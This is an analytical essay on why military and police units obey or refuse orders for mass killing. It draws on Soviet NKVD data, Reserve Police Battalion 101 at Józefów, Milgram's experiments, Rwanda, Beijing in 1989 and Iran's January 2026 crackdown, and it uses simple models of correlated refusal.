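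A second leader makes one person's refusal less likely to stop a whole unit. Suppose a unit refuses only if both its leaders do, and each would refuse one order in a hundred. If they decide independently, the unit refuses one order in 10,000. If a tenth of their refusals have a cause that affects both, such as an order that appals everyone, then by the beta-factor formula the unit refuses about one in 900. The second leader therefore protects the ruler much better against private doubts than against shared ones.

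In May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded China's 38th Group Army, refused to lead it against the demonstrators in Beijing. His political commissar and other officers took the troops to the capital without him, and in June those troops did some of the worst killing. A military court later sent Xu to prison.

But the political system can become a shared cause of failure. In October 2025 the Chinese Communist Party expelled Admiral Miao Hua, who had run the armed forces' political department since 2017 and so had great influence over promotions. If the person who vets officers is corrupt or disloyal, many units may have bad commanders for the same reason.

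### Secret police in Soviet divisions

The effect of political officers in the Red Army is hard to measure because nearly every unit had them. The number of secret police varied much more. In *Fratricidal Coercion in Modern War*, Lyall and Zhukov (2025) used that variation to study what happens when an army threatens or attacks its own soldiers to make them fight. They left out political officers responsible for ideological training, so their results concern surveillance and punishment and provide little evidence about belief.

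The secret police, the NKVD, had officers in army units who could detain and punish deserters without a military court. From September 1941 these officers also commanded blocking companies of ordinary soldiers, who patrolled behind the front to catch anyone who fled. Lyall and Zhukov tracked 1,048 divisions from June 1941 to May 1945. A division had ten NKVD officers on average, but the number ranged from none to 243. The analysis accounts for differences in the usual level of losses between divisions, battles and months.

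The main results show what happened when the number of NKVD officers in a division doubled:

| Outcome | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Missing, as a share of monthly losses | −1.4 |
| Captured, as a share of monthly losses | −0.2 |
| Deserted, as a share of monthly losses | −0.06 |
| Killed, as a share of monthly losses | +0.52 |
| Soldiers who received medals for valour | −0.34 |

So fewer soldiers fled, more died, and fewer earned medals for bravery. Lyall and Zhukov calculate that in an average division this meant two fewer missing soldiers and three more deaths a month. That ratio looks doubtful. They apply the change in missing soldiers to the 137 who went missing in an average month and the change in deaths to the 549 who died, but both changes are shares of total losses. Measured against that total, the fall in missing soldiers is nearly three times the rise in deaths.

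The NKVD seems to have sent more officers to divisions where it expected soldiers to flee. This makes the lower rate of flight more impressive, since more soldiers in those divisions should otherwise have fled. But the NKVD also sent more officers to units in closer contact with the enemy, which could explain some of the deaths.

Lyall and Zhukov also compared two similar rifle divisions that fought side by side near Leningrad in the autumn of 1941. Personnel records for October show how their losses differed:

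| | 168th Division | 90th Division |
|---|---|---|
| NKVD officers | 57 | 1 |
| Killed | 34% | 19% |
| Missing | 34% | 34% |
| Captured | 4% | 20% |
| Medals for valour | 2% | 5% |

The 168th attacked repeatedly and took heavy losses. The 90th made a single counterattack in six weeks, and its commanders avoided advances partly because they feared soldiers would use them to desert. An officer recalled that blocking detachments stopped groups of deserters on the road to Leningrad and sent them back to the front. This affected the spread of desertion as well as individual flight, because soldiers who might have followed the deserters saw them return.

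Comparing two divisions isn't conclusive, though. Three of the 90th's commanders died in battle within about three months, which could have caused disorder even without the secret police. And although the share of losses recorded as missing was higher in the 90th in September, it was the same in both divisions in October.

Lyall and Zhukov examined 526 land battles in 75 wars between 1939 and 2011 to find out whether the Soviet pattern holds elsewhere. Armies with blocking detachments had fewer missing soldiers but more killed and wounded, and their casualties were higher relative to the enemy's. There was no clear difference in the number captured. About 28 per cent of the states that used blocking detachments won their wars, compared with 37 per cent of those that didn't. Armies may turn to blocking detachments because they are already losing, so these figures don't show that coercion causes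 defeat.

### Soldiers who grew up near the arrests

Fear of punishment can begin long before a soldier joins the army. In *Fighting for Tyranny*, Rozenas, Talibova and Zhukov (2022) studied 11.6 million soldiers born in Soviet Russia and counted the prewar political arrests near each soldier's birthplace. They compared soldiers born within the same 25-kilometre-wide area, then soldiers born near regional borders where the secret police on one side had made unusually many arrests.

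Soldiers born near 32 arrests were more likely to be killed or wounded than those born near none. The estimated increase was 1.8 percentage points in the first comparison and 6.3 in the second, against an average of 21 per cent. These soldiers were less likely to receive medals, by 0.7 or 3.1 points, against an average of 18 per cent. They were also less likely to flee, be captured or be punished for misconduct, by 0.4 or 1.8 points, but these estimates are less certain.

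Commanders might have sent distrusted soldiers to more dangerous places and denied them medals. Rozenas and colleagues found the same differences between soldiers who served in the same units at the same time. They also found no sign that soldiers from heavily repressed places were more likely to join units that faced more enemy fire. But they can't rule out discrimination entirely.

Their explanation is that repression has two effects. It makes people less willing to fight for the state, but also more afraid of what the state will do if they don't. Let ω be a soldier's own motivation, A the effort that his commander orders, and r the repression he has seen. If α measures how much repression alienates him and δ how much it frightens him, then a soldier who would otherwise do less than the order requires makes an effort of:

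(ω − αr + δrA) / (1 + δr)

A soldier whose motivation still exceeds the order has no punishment to fear, so his effort is simply ω − αr. Suppose the order requires an effort of 10, alienation takes away 2 points (αr = 2), and fear has a weight of 3 (δr = 3). The last column is an extension of the model, in which the threat disappears but the alienation remains:

| Own motivation | No repression | Under repression | After the threat disappears |
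|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| 8 | 8 | 9 | 6 |
| 14 | 14 | 12 | 12 |

Repression narrows the gap between the least and most willing soldiers from 10 points to 4. If the threat then disappears, the reluctant soldiers do less than they would have if nobody had repressed them.

There is some evidence of this narrowing in whole units. Rozenas and colleagues built an index of resolve from outcomes associated with gaining ground, such as more medals and fewer missing soldiers. Among units with more soldiers from heavily repressed places, the weakest did better than expected and the strongest did worse. The average score rose by only 0.06 standard deviations.

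Soviet soldiers came to behave more alike despite their differences. A page from Library of Social Science (2016) describes them as divided by generation, class, ethnicity and politics, with victims of Stalin fighting beside people who had gained from his rule. One badly wounded soldier, whose family the state had classed as rich peasants, thought Stalin was a demon. Soldiers can therefore differ greatly in their opinions but much less in their behaviour.

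### Comradeship or ideology in the German army

Historians have argued for decades about why German soldiers kept fighting in the Second World War when they were clearly losing. The sociologists Edward Shils and Morris Janowitz, who relied heavily on interviews with prisoners, gave the most influential answer in 1948. They concluded that a soldier kept fighting as long as his squad or company met his basic needs and gave him affection and respect. Most soldiers cared little about Nazi doctrine, although a minority of committed Nazis helped hold the groups together. Allied propaganda against the regime had little effect on a soldier whose group was intact.

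The historian Omer Bartov objected in *Hitler's Army* (1991) that such groups could not have survived on the Eastern Front, where units lost men faster than the survivors could get to know their replacements. He argues that the army kept fighting because of Nazi indoctrination, together with savage discipline. Military courts had well over 10,000 German soldiers executed. Christoph Rass later studied one infantry division and found that many wounded men returned to their old units, so the groups may have lasted longer than Bartov thought.

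Statistical work on propaganda gives Bartov some support. Benjamin Barber and Charles Miller (2019) used differences in radio reception to estimate German soldiers' exposure to Nazi broadcasts, and found that those with more exposure received more decorations for bravery. But armies give medals for unusual initiative, so this doesn't show whether propaganda kept ordinary soldiers from giving up. The result is also compatible with Shils and Janowitz's account, since a few committed believers could have held together groups of men who were fighting mainly for one another.

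People also respond differently to the same message. Maja Adena and colleagues (2015) found that Nazi radio increased hostility to Jews in places with a long history of antisemitism, but reduced it where there had been little. The study covered civilians, but if soldiers respond the same way, indoctrination could make some units differ more even as it makes others more alike.

For an army, the weak correlation that ideology may produce among all soldiers matters far more than the strong correlation that comradeship produces within small groups. Suppose an army has 100,000 soldiers in groups of ten, and everyone in a group always does the same thing. If the groups decide separately, the formula used earlier for blocks of soldiers makes the army equivalent to 10,000 independent soldiers, so a large part of it is very unlikely to fail at once. Now suppose that comradeship has no effect, but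 a shared ideology creates a correlation of just 0.01 between any two soldiers. The army is then equivalent to only about 100 independent soldiers.

Comradeship can also help soldiers refuse. *If Only This War Would End* (Zroka, 2013) studies the German army of 1918, whose soldiers were tired of the war and increasingly knew they could not win it. Most kept fighting, and the army suffered close to 400,000 casualties in the last six weeks. Zroka argues that the authorities could easily suppress a soldier who resisted alone, and that soldiers no longer trusted one another enough to resist together, because heavy casualties had brought constant turnover and the men had fewer experiences in common.

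This weakens part of Bartov's argument. If soldiers in 1918 fought on after their groups had broken down and they had stopped caring about victory, then soldiers who did the same in 1944 were not necessarily believers.

### Fewer failures or larger ones?

Suppose each of twenty battalions has a level of resolve, and refuses orders if a crisis pushes it below zero. The average level is 2. In a diverse force the levels follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, while in a uniform one the standard deviation is 0.5. A crisis takes the same amount away from every battalion:

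| Resolve lost in the crisis | Average refusals, diverse force | Average refusals, uniform force |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | Under 0.001 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 19.5 |

In ordinary times and small crises, making the battalions alike removes nearly all refusals. In the worst crisis, the chance that all twenty refuse is 63 per cent in the uniform force and 3 per cent in the diverse one. A ruler who faces only small crises would be right to prefer uniformity. The Soviet data suggest a much smaller narrowing than the one in this example, so the example exaggerates both the benefit and the danger of uniformity.

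The Red Army of 1941 had political officers, secret police and soldiers who had lived through Stalin's terror, yet half of its losses in the first year of the war were soldiers who went missing or became prisoners. Some soldiers deserted in large groups, and *What Are We Fighting for?* (2014) describes a group of two hundred. German encirclements explain many of these losses, but they also put soldiers beyond the reach of anyone who could punish them.

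Japan is a clearer case of uniform conduct reversing suddenly. The army taught soldiers that surrender was a disgrace, and garrisons often fought until almost everyone was dead. On 15 August 1945 Emperor Hirohito announced by radio that Japan would accept the Allies' terms, and within weeks several million troops had laid down their arms. A few officers had seized the palace the night before to stop the broadcast, and a few stragglers held out for years. Devotion to the emperor had kept soldiers from surrendering in hopeless positions, but it also helped a single announcement end resistance almost everywhere.

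East Germany's army never fought to save the system it had sworn to defend. It lost its doctrine when the ruling party, to which nearly all its officers belonged, gave up its monopoly on power in December 1989. Soldiers at the Beelitz garrison went on strike in January, and protests spread to other bases. The army shrank from about 170,000 to about 90,000 by the time Germany reunified in October 1990, partly because the government had shortened conscription.

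The Soviet armed forces lasted longer than their party. After the failed coup of August 1991, the authorities banned party organisations from the military and closed its political administration. Most units still followed their commanders, and in 1992 the new states took over many of the forces on their territory. Most soldiers and officers in Ukraine swore a new oath. The new government wanted them and let them keep their jobs, whereas West Germany had little use for most East German officers. Losing a doctrine may do less damage to a force when another employer is ready to take it over.

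In October 1942, commissars in every Red Army unit lost the power to block commanders' orders. The following month, Soviet forces encircled a German army at Stalingrad. The secret police were still in place, so this shows only that the army could do without the commissars' veto.

Coercion can hold an army together but also give it a weak point. Lyall and Zhukov note that an army with blocking detachments may last longer than expected by observers who see the detachments as a sign of approaching collapse. They also suggest that an enemy could attack the detachments to give unwilling soldiers a way to escape.

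### Iran in January 2026

Iran's Revolutionary Guards have their own ground, naval and air forces and command the Basij, a volunteer militia. Clerics who represent the Supreme Leader oversee political teaching in these forces. Iran also has a large police force with its own riot units, so last winter's protests allow a rough comparison between ideological forces and more ordinary ones.

The protests began over the economy on 28 December 2025 and spread to all 31 provinces. On the evening of 8 January the government cut off internet and telephone services. The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission* (2026) states that police special forces, Guards, armed Basij and plainclothes agents deployed to protest sites that night. Over the next two days protesters reportedly died in at least nine provinces, and witnesses in three cities saw security forces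 fire on crowds with weapons including rifles and heavy machine guns.

Iran's security forces wrongfully obeyed orders on a huge scale. The government announced 3,117 deaths, but a human rights organisation that the UN mission considers credible estimated over 7,000, including at least 200 members of the security forces. Human Rights Watch's *Iran tsunami of arbitrary arrests enforced disappearances* (2026) calls the killings of 8 and 9 January countrywide massacres.

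A shared order explains some of the timing. On 9 January the National Security Council reportedly told the forces to act "without any restraint". In Iran International's *Witness recounts ‘main killing’ during intensified crackdown in Fardis* (2026), a protester from a city near Tehran says that few people died there on the 8th, when the size of the crowd surprised the security forces, and that the next day Guards and special police let the protest begin and then opened fire. But one Tehran hospital reportedly received more than 200 injured people within an hour on the evening of the 8th. Either commanders there had earlier orders, or some units acted without waiting for the Council's order.

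Indoctrination is a less convincing explanation, because the Fardis witness said special police were beside the Guards when the shooting began. The commander of the police special forces denied that they had used firearms on protesters. If the witness is right, people whom the state had not chosen mainly for their beliefs also took part in the killing.

In *Interviews with the Riot Police in Iran* (Saberi, 2026), an anonymous Kurdish officer wrote on 7 January that everyone he knew at his station believed the regime was collapsing. He had joined for the income, opposed using deadly force, and expected his superiors to kill him if he disobeyed. In the models of expectations, officers start to desert when they think a ruler is doomed. But this officer's superiors, almost all Shia, kept their decisions from Sunni officers like him, so he may have had little idea what other units would do. The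 communications blackout the next day would have made it even harder to find out.

There is no reliable count of refusals. In *Iran's authorities are waging war on citizens, Pahlavi tells CNN* (Iran International, 2026), the exiled prince Reza Pahlavi said that some security personnel had not reported for duty and that several police officers had died for declining to take part. Pahlavi was trying to encourage the uprising, so he had an interest in such reports. *Crackdown agent recounts January killings in Tehran* (Alavi, 2026) gives the account of a man named Kazem, who says he served for two nights without shooting anyone, but watched others shoot and helped load bodies into trucks. He too has reason to play down his part. If he is telling the truth, some members of the forces avoided killing without hindering the operation, and a list of units that refused would not include their conduct.

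The obedience may have been less secure than it looked. The Wall Street Journal's *The 48 Hours When Iran’s Future Hung in the Balance* (2026) concludes that the uprising came close to succeeding. But large crowds can bring a regime close to falling even if its forces stay loyal.

Weeks later, American and Israeli airstrikes that began on 28 February killed Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei, the man at the centre of the Iranian forces' doctrine. The UN Human Rights Council's *Consolidated findings of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission* (2026) reports that they also killed the Guards' commander, Mohammad Pakpour. Iran still retaliated with attacks across the region. But a foreign attack may rally soldiers who would hesitate to shoot their neighbours, so the retaliation is weak evidence of whether they would obey another order to fire on a crowd. By mid-April, Saberi's officer was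 getting a new superior every week, and hardly anyone stayed on the bases for fear of bombs. He described his colleagues as broken, angry and afraid to remain at their posts, but he was still serving.

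## Why do ordinary units obey orders for mass killing?

Iran's government had chosen and taught many of the forces that fired on crowds in January 2026. Ordinary units with no such preparation have also killed large numbers of civilians when ordered to. When units made up of very different people all carry out such an order, their variety has failed as a safeguard, although the ruler sees a perfectly reliable force. One of the best-documented cases is a battalion of German policemen whose commander allowed them to refuse.

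### Józefów, 13 July 1942

Reserve Police Battalion 101 had about 500 men, most of them from Hamburg. *One Day in Jozefow* (Browning, 1991) reconstructs its conduct from West German interrogations of 210 former members. Their average age was 39, and about a quarter belonged to the Nazi Party. They were dockers, lorry drivers, waiters and salesmen who had grown up before Hitler took power, and nobody had selected or trained them to kill civilians.

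In July 1942 the battalion received orders to go to Józefów, a Polish village where about 1,800 Jews lived. The policemen were to send the young men to a labour camp and shoot everyone else, about 1,500 people. Major Wilhelm Trapp told his officers the day before the shooting. One of them, Lieutenant Buchmann, said he could not take part and was assigned to escort the labourers instead. Trapp told the other ranks at dawn, with tears in his eyes. He said that the order came from above, and reminded them that bombs were falling on women and children in Germany. Then he said that any of the older men who did not feel up to it could step out.

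After a pause, one man stepped forward. His captain began to berate him, but Trapp told the captain to be quiet. Ten or twelve others then joined the man. This looks like the start of a cascade, since everyone had just seen that refusal was safe, but it stopped at less than 3 per cent of the battalion.

More men got out of the shooting later in the day. The captain of the first company refused several who asked for other work, but his first sergeant gave guard duty to those who asked him. Some men in the second company lingered by the trucks and looked busy. Others shot one or two people and then asked to stop, or missed on purpose until an officer excused them. In *Ordinary Men*, Browning (2024) estimates that perhaps 10 per cent of the battalion, and no more than 20 per cent, did not become killers. That would be 50 to 100 men, several times the number who stepped forward in front of everyone.

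Quiet evasion is much less likely to spread than open refusal. A policeman in the forest couldn't tell whether an absent comrade had refused or was guarding a road. Men who asked to stop also tended to plead weak nerves instead of saying that the killing was wrong, so anyone who heard learned only that a comrade was unfit for it.

The evasions did not save the villagers, because when the shooting went too slowly to finish by nightfall, officers sent the second company to join in. By dusk about 1,500 people were dead. Browning knows of no other commander who so openly invited his men to abstain, yet the battalion carried out its orders to kill, as other units did.

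### What refusal cost

After the war, many defendants said they would have been killed for refusing. *Ordinary Soldiers* (Prescott, Beorn and colleagues, 2016), a case study for training American officers, cites an analysis of 85 cases in which German soldiers, police or SS men refused to shoot Jews or Soviet prisoners. In 49 cases, nothing happened to the person who refused. The rest led to penalties such as 15 reprimands, 14 transfers and 3 postings to combat units at the front, and one man went to prison. The historian David Kitterman later found 135 refusals by individuals or groups and told a conference that none of these people had been killed for refusing, according to the Deseret News article *Not All Died for Trying to Protect Jews*.

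A collection like this could miss men who died and left no testimony. But defence lawyers at the trials had a strong reason to look for such men, because even one execution would have helped their clients. According to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Study Punctures Myth About Members of the Nazi SS*, the lawyers could not produce an example of a man executed or sent to a concentration camp for disobeying an order to kill Jews.

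The consequences of refusing to shoot in Battalion 101 were mostly social. Buchmann told Trapp that he would join no further operations against Jews unless explicitly ordered to, and Trapp gave the orders for those operations to Buchmann's deputy instead. Buchmann later got a transfer home and a promotion. Another man who had not joined the shooters got extra guard duty and no promotion, and his officers considered him "no man". Soldiers in other units may have believed that they would face a firing squad for refusing, but the men who heard Trapp's offer had much less reason to believe this.

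The authorities were far harsher towards people who tried to spread refusal than towards those who refused independently. Members of killing units could abstain, but those who encouraged others to do so faced courts martial for undermining morale. Nikolaus Hornig, an army lieutenant serving in a police battalion, refused in November 1941 to help execute 780 Soviet prisoners, and he told his troops that the order was illegal. SS and police courts tried him for disobedience and for undermining his troops' fighting spirit, but convicted him only of the second charge. He spent the rest of the war in Buchenwald concentration camp, though he kept his rank and pay.

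### Conformity or hatred

Browning and the political scientist Daniel Goldhagen read the same interrogations but drew different conclusions. Browning emphasises conformity, careerism and deference to authority. Goldhagen's book *Hitler's Willing Executioners* argues that the policemen killed because they shared an especially virulent antisemitism with most other Germans and thought the killing was just. Their debate at a symposium in Washington was published as *The “Willing Executioners”/“Ordinary Men” Debate* (Goldhagen, Browning and Wieseltier, 1996).

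Goldhagen pointed out that officers in at least nine police battalions told their men they did not have to kill. A member of Battalion 101 testified that the firing squads always had enough volunteers and officers sometimes had to leave some behind. Policemen ordered copies of photographs of the killings as souvenirs. In the last weeks of the war, guards on a forced march from a camp at Helmbrechts killed 275 of 580 Jewish women, after one of SS leader Heinrich Himmler's adjutants had ordered them to stop the killing. They killed none of the roughly 600 non-Jewish women who had set out on the same march.

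Browning replied with cases in which Germans killed people who were not Jews. In January 1943, men from the same battalion were on their way to the cinema when they heard that Poles had shot a German policeman. They went to the village of Niezdów, shot twelve to fifteen elderly Poles, burned the village down and returned to the cinema. Browning also considered fourteen young men from Luxembourg in the battalion, who had grown up outside German political culture. A German witness said they took part in every operation. Two of them later wrote memoirs that recorded every small act of resistance but never mentioned Jews. Browning infers that they killed like everyone else, since they would surely have boasted of refusing. This evidence is suggestive, but it relies on what the memoirs leave out and on one witness, who wrongly remembered the Luxembourgers as career policemen.

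Much of the dispute is about how historians should treat testimony that excuses the speaker. Goldhagen discarded such testimony unless something else confirmed it, because killers lie. But this rule removes most evidence of reluctance, so the killers are bound to look willing. Browning described a policeman who told investigators in 1964 that he remembered only a few minor deportations. Two days later the man came back uninvited and said that he had deliberately missed his fourth victim at Józefów, run into the woods and vomited. Goldhagen's rule would exclude this account, although the man seems to have returned only to clear his conscience.

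Little of the evidence comes from people who had no need to excuse themselves. One such witness was Oswald Rufeisen, a Jew who passed as a Pole and worked for eight months as an interpreter at a German police post in Mir, in what is now Belarus. He recalled that three of the thirteen Germans there always stayed away from operations against Jews, and that nobody bothered them about it. He described the second in command as a sadist, but thought many of the others saw killing Jews as dirty, unlike fighting partisans. Three out of thirteen is compatible with Browning's estimate for Battalion 101, though the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 5 to 54 per cent.

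Goldhagen also objected to the peer pressure explanation, arguing that if most of the policemen had disapproved of the killing, the pressure would have pushed them to refuse. His argument holds only if the men knew one another's opinions. At Józefów they had moments to decide and no chance to talk. Afterwards most of them were bitter about the killing, but the subject became taboo, so each man could go on thinking he was unusual in feeling that way. As in Kuran's theory of concealed preferences, a group can enforce a norm that many of its members privately dislike.

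The Niezdów killings suggest that the men did not need to hate Jews to kill civilians. The Helmbrechts march suggests that hatred could keep people killing after the orders had stopped, which obedience and careerism do not easily explain. Hatred and the fear of looking weak are both shared causes that would make many men obey at once, but they differ in how easily that obedience could break. If men obeyed mainly because they thought everyone else would, a few open refusals should have changed their minds. At Józefów about a dozen men refused with their commander's permission, and hardly anyone followed.

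### One order, three commanders

Even when nearly everyone in a company obeys, companies may differ from one another. The historian Waitman Beorn found an unusually clear example in the German army. In early October 1941 Major Alfred Commichau, who commanded a battalion of the 691st Infantry Regiment in occupied Belarus, ordered his three company commanders to kill all the Jews in their areas. The details of their backgrounds come from Prescott and colleagues and the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *691st Regiment in October 1941*:

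| Commander | Background | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Josef Sibille, 47 | First World War veteran, Nazi Party member, local leader of a Nazi teachers' group | Refused |
| Hermann Kuhls, 33 | Party member since 1929, also in the SS | Began shooting at once |
| Friedrich Nöll, 44 | First World War veteran, teacher, four years in the SA, the party's paramilitary wing | Delayed, then obeyed |

Kuhls acted predictably. But Sibille and Nöll had similar records, and a recruiter trying to screen out officers who might refuse could not easily have told them apart.

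Nöll ignored the order until Commichau repeated it in writing. He then asked for volunteers and got none, so he told his first sergeant, Emil Zimber, to carry it out. Zimber read the order to a platoon that had just come back from a night operation. The soldiers were indignant, but he told them that orders were orders, and they shot 114 people in the village of Krucha. *A Calculus of Complicity* (Beorn, 2011) describes how Private Wilhelm Magel and a former divinity student stood in front of their victims and did not aim. Zimber had a local policeman kill the victims instead and let the two men go back to guard duty.

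When Nöll asked for volunteers to kill, none of his soldiers came forward. Trapp let his policemen come forward if they wanted to avoid killing, and about a dozen out of 500 did. Nearly everyone in both units stayed in the ranks, even though this meant not volunteering to kill in the first case and taking part in the second. That is hard to reconcile with Goldhagen's view that such men were eager to kill. It also suggests that private reluctance will not prevent a massacre, because the soldiers who would not volunteer at Krucha killed when they were ordered to.

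Sibille told Commichau that his company would not shoot any Jews unless it caught them with partisans. Commichau gave him three days to comply and asked when he would finally be hard. "In this case, never," Sibille answered. Other officers in the battalion thought he was soft, but he seems to have suffered no further consequences. Much of this comes from a letter he wrote to a prosecutor after the war, when he had an obvious reason to make himself look good.

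The officer refused to pass on the order, so his soldiers didn't each have to find the courage to refuse it. A battalion whose soldiers follow their company commanders makes only about as many independent decisions as it has companies, much like an army that defects in blocks. Three cases are too few to show how often officers refuse, but they suggest that obedience varies mostly between officers rather than among the soldiers under them.

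An officer's private opinion matters only if it changes the orders he gives. Witnesses said Trapp complained bitterly about the order at Józefów and wept like a child, but he still gave it and excused only a few dozen men. Sibille's scruples kept his whole company from killing.

### What Milgram's experiments add

Historians can't rerun Józefów with one detail changed, but psychologists have run experiments on a milder form of obedience. In the early 1960s Stanley Milgram, at Yale University, told participants to give a man an electric shock each time he made a mistake in a memory test. The voltage rose in thirty steps to 450. The man was an actor and the shocks were fake, but he shouted, demanded to stop and eventually fell silent, while an experimenter told the participant to go on. Milgram varied the details, and his book *Obedience to Authority* (1974) reports how many people continued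 to the end:

| Version | Participants | Continued to 450 volts |
|---|---|---|
| The participant gives the shocks alone | 40 | 65% |
| Two fellow teachers refuse partway through | 40 | 10% |
| Someone else gives the shocks while the participant reads out or records answers | 40 | 93% |
| Two experimenters give contradictory instructions | 20 | 0 |

The two fellow teachers were also actors. One quit at 150 volts and the other at 210, and the experimenter did nothing to them except insist that they continue. Participants therefore learned that refusing was both reasonable and safe. These refusals had a far larger effect than anything at Józefów, perhaps because two out of three people in a room had refused, compared with a dozen out of 500 in a field. Milgram's participants were also strangers who would never need to rely on one another in combat.

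One person's refusal may not be enough to make others refuse. In a 2009 study, Jerry Burger repeated part of Milgram's obedience experiment but stopped everyone at 150 volts for ethical reasons. About 70 per cent of participants were ready to go further, compared with 63 per cent of those who had seen a fellow teacher refuse, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The version of Milgram's experiment in which someone else gave the shocks resembles what Battalion 101 did after Józefów. Its men usually surrounded a ghetto while auxiliaries drove people onto the trains and shot those who could not walk. The auxiliaries had been recruited from Soviet prisoners of war and trained at a camp called Trawniki. Decades later the policemen described these operations with detachment and said they had only been in the cordon. Division of labour helps explain why the later operations troubled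 them less, but it can't explain Józefów itself, where each policeman walked into the forest beside the person he was about to shoot.

The 65 per cent obedience rate comes from one version of Milgram's experiment. Nick Haslam and colleagues (2014) pooled 21 versions with 740 participants and found that about 44 per cent continued to the end. Because obedience varies with the situation, the choices of people who face the same situation can be correlated. Suppose two soldiers always face the same situation, which is equally likely to be one where 65 per cent obey or one where 10 per cent do. The correlation between their choices is then about 0.32.

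Psychologists also disagree about why people continued. Milgram thought participants stopped seeing themselves as responsible and became instruments of the experimenter. Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam argue that they continued because they identified with the experimenter and believed in the scientific project. With a colleague, they asked people to read descriptions of different versions of Milgram's experiment and judge how far each would lead participants to identify with the experimenter or with the victim. Milgram's participants had obeyed more in the versions judged to encourage identification with the experimenter, and less in those judged to encourage identification with the victim.

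They also point to the experimenter's scripted prompts. The last one, which told participants that they had no choice, was the closest to a direct order, and none of Burger's participants continued after hearing it. But the experimenter used it only on people who had already objected several times, so this may show only that people who were already resisting kept resisting. Gina Perry and colleagues (2020) found in Milgram's records that participants who believed the shocks really hurt were more likely to stop, so the experiments probably overstate how many people will knowingly injure someone.

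If Reicher and Haslam are right, soldiers who obey a criminal order are often helping a cause they see as their own. This view lies between Browning's and Goldhagen's, because the cause may be the nation, the regiment or the war as well as hatred of the victims. Commichau told Sibille that killing Jews was a way to get peace from the partisans, and Trapp mentioned the bombing of German cities.

### Who killed in Rwanda

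In Rwanda between April and July 1994, soldiers, militias and civilians from the Hutu majority killed at least half a million people, most of them from the Tutsi minority. Many of the killers were farmers mobilised by local officials and militia leaders, so they had less training than soldiers and did not live in barracks.

The political scientist Scott Straus interviewed 210 convicted perpetrators in Rwanda for *The Order of Genocide* (2006). He estimates that 175,000 to 210,000 people took part in the violence, or about 14 to 17 per cent of adult Hutu men. Most of those he interviewed were ordinary in age, education and occupation, and few described a long-standing hatred of their Tutsi neighbours. They more often said they had joined because other Hutus pressed them to, or because they were frightened and angry about the war with Tutsi-led rebels. Prisoners have reason to blame pressure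 rather than hatred, and Goldhagen raised the same difficulty about the German policemen's testimony.

On these figures, more than four-fifths of Hutu men did not take part, yet the genocide killed most of the Tutsis in the country. A determined minority can do the killing, so a safeguard that depends on most people declining to kill is weak.

Omar McDoom studied who belonged to that minority. In a 2013 paper he mapped the homes of 3,426 residents of one community and found that men were more likely to take part if a larger share of their household or near neighbours did. In another study he found that participants had larger social networks than non-participants, with more ties to other participants. Participation was therefore not independent, though the pattern could have come from influence between neighbours, a militia leader who recruited along one road, or a grievance shared by people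 on one hillside.

Local leaders made a difference, as they did in Belarus, but usually not for long. Jean-Baptiste Habyalimana, the prefect of Butare in the south and the only Tutsi prefect in the country, kept large-scale killing out of most of his prefecture for nearly two weeks, and Tutsis from elsewhere fled there. The government then dismissed him, the interim president visited and told people to get to work, and soldiers and militias began massacres within days. In the commune of Giti, where the mayor prevented killings, the rebels arrived before the government could overrule him.

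### Beijing in 1989

The Chinese government also had to replace a leader who refused, Xu Qinxian of the 38th Group Army. What he had told his superiors was a matter of rumour until November 2025, when someone leaked six hours of footage of his secret trial, according to Human Rights Watch's *China* (2026). Human Rights in China's *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025) is an English transcript.

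On 18 May 1989 Xu, who was in hospital with a kidney stone, left to receive his orders. He was to send 15,000 armed soldiers and 200 to 300 armoured vehicles into the city by the 20th. He objected that this was a political movement and needed a political solution, and suggested keeping the field army in the suburbs as a deterrent. He asked how troops could carry out such a task when good and bad people were mixed together in the crowd. He added that his superiors could appoint him and could also dismiss him.

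They insisted that he at least pass on the order. Xu telephoned his political commissar, Wang Fuyi, from the duty room and relayed it. According to Wang, Xu said that he could not command the operation and that the others should decide who would. Xu told the court that the unit should resolutely carry out the order, but that he was unwilling to take part. He had an obvious reason to play down his resistance at his trial, but the prosecution's witness confirmed that he had passed the order on.

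Xu's refusal removed one general and left the chain of command intact. He neither asked his officers to join him nor held back his troops, and because every large unit had two leaders, the army could carry on without one of them. His defence lawyer argued that Xu's conduct was passive non-execution rather than obstruction or incitement to rebel. According to Human Rights Watch, Xu reportedly received a five-year sentence.

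Other units wavered too. Crowds blocked many of the troops who tried to enter Beijing on 20 May, and the army pulled them back. The government then had two weeks to bring in more units, keep soldiers away from the residents who had been arguing with them, and teach them that they faced a counter-revolutionary riot. On the night of 3 June the 38th Group Army shot its way towards Tiananmen Square from the west under a new commander. According to the historian Wu Renhua, who took part in the protests, the 28th Group Army stopped among angry crowds on the morning of 4 June, and its soldiers abandoned dozens of vehicles. A division of the 39th, whose commander reportedly claimed to have lost radio contact, stayed on the outskirts until the killing was mostly over.

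According to press reports of an internal army account, about 110 officers seriously breached discipline and 1,400 soldiers dropped their weapons and ran. Those soldiers were around 1 per cent of the well over 100,000 troops involved. The more serious refusals clustered under particular commanders, who delayed or lost contact instead of refusing openly and giving others an example to follow. News of Xu's stand did get out. Prosecutors read the court foreign reports about it and leaflets from the square that called him a hero. But soldiers whose officers controlled what they read may never have heard of it, and those who did had no general to follow, since Xu had gone back to hospital.

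The government had also brought in units from several military regions, so it did not depend on any one of them. Even if the whole 38th Group Army had mutinied, other armies could have taken its place, although a mutiny that large might have changed what their commanders expected of one another.

### Replacing those who refuse

A list of known refusals greatly understates how often people refused. Kitterman found 135 cases, while Goldhagen thinks well over 100,000 Germans took part in the Holocaust, which would suggest about one refusal for every 740 perpetrators. But if Browning's estimate is right, Battalion 101 alone had 50 to 100 men who did not kill. Most of them did something else that day, and appear in the record only because prosecutors questioned the battalion twenty years later. So perhaps 10 to 20% of men who had the chance to abstain did so, while open refusal by a whole unit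 was rare.

Abstention on that scale barely reduces what a unit can do. The first company at Józefów began shooting with two squads of about 35 men each. About 86 per cent of the battalion would have had to refuse before the officers ran short of seventy shooters. One policeman said he had not taken up Trapp's offer partly because he thought the Jews were not going to escape anyway. He was probably right, and such reasoning spreads easily because anyone who expects to be replaced can conclude that refusing would achieve nothing.

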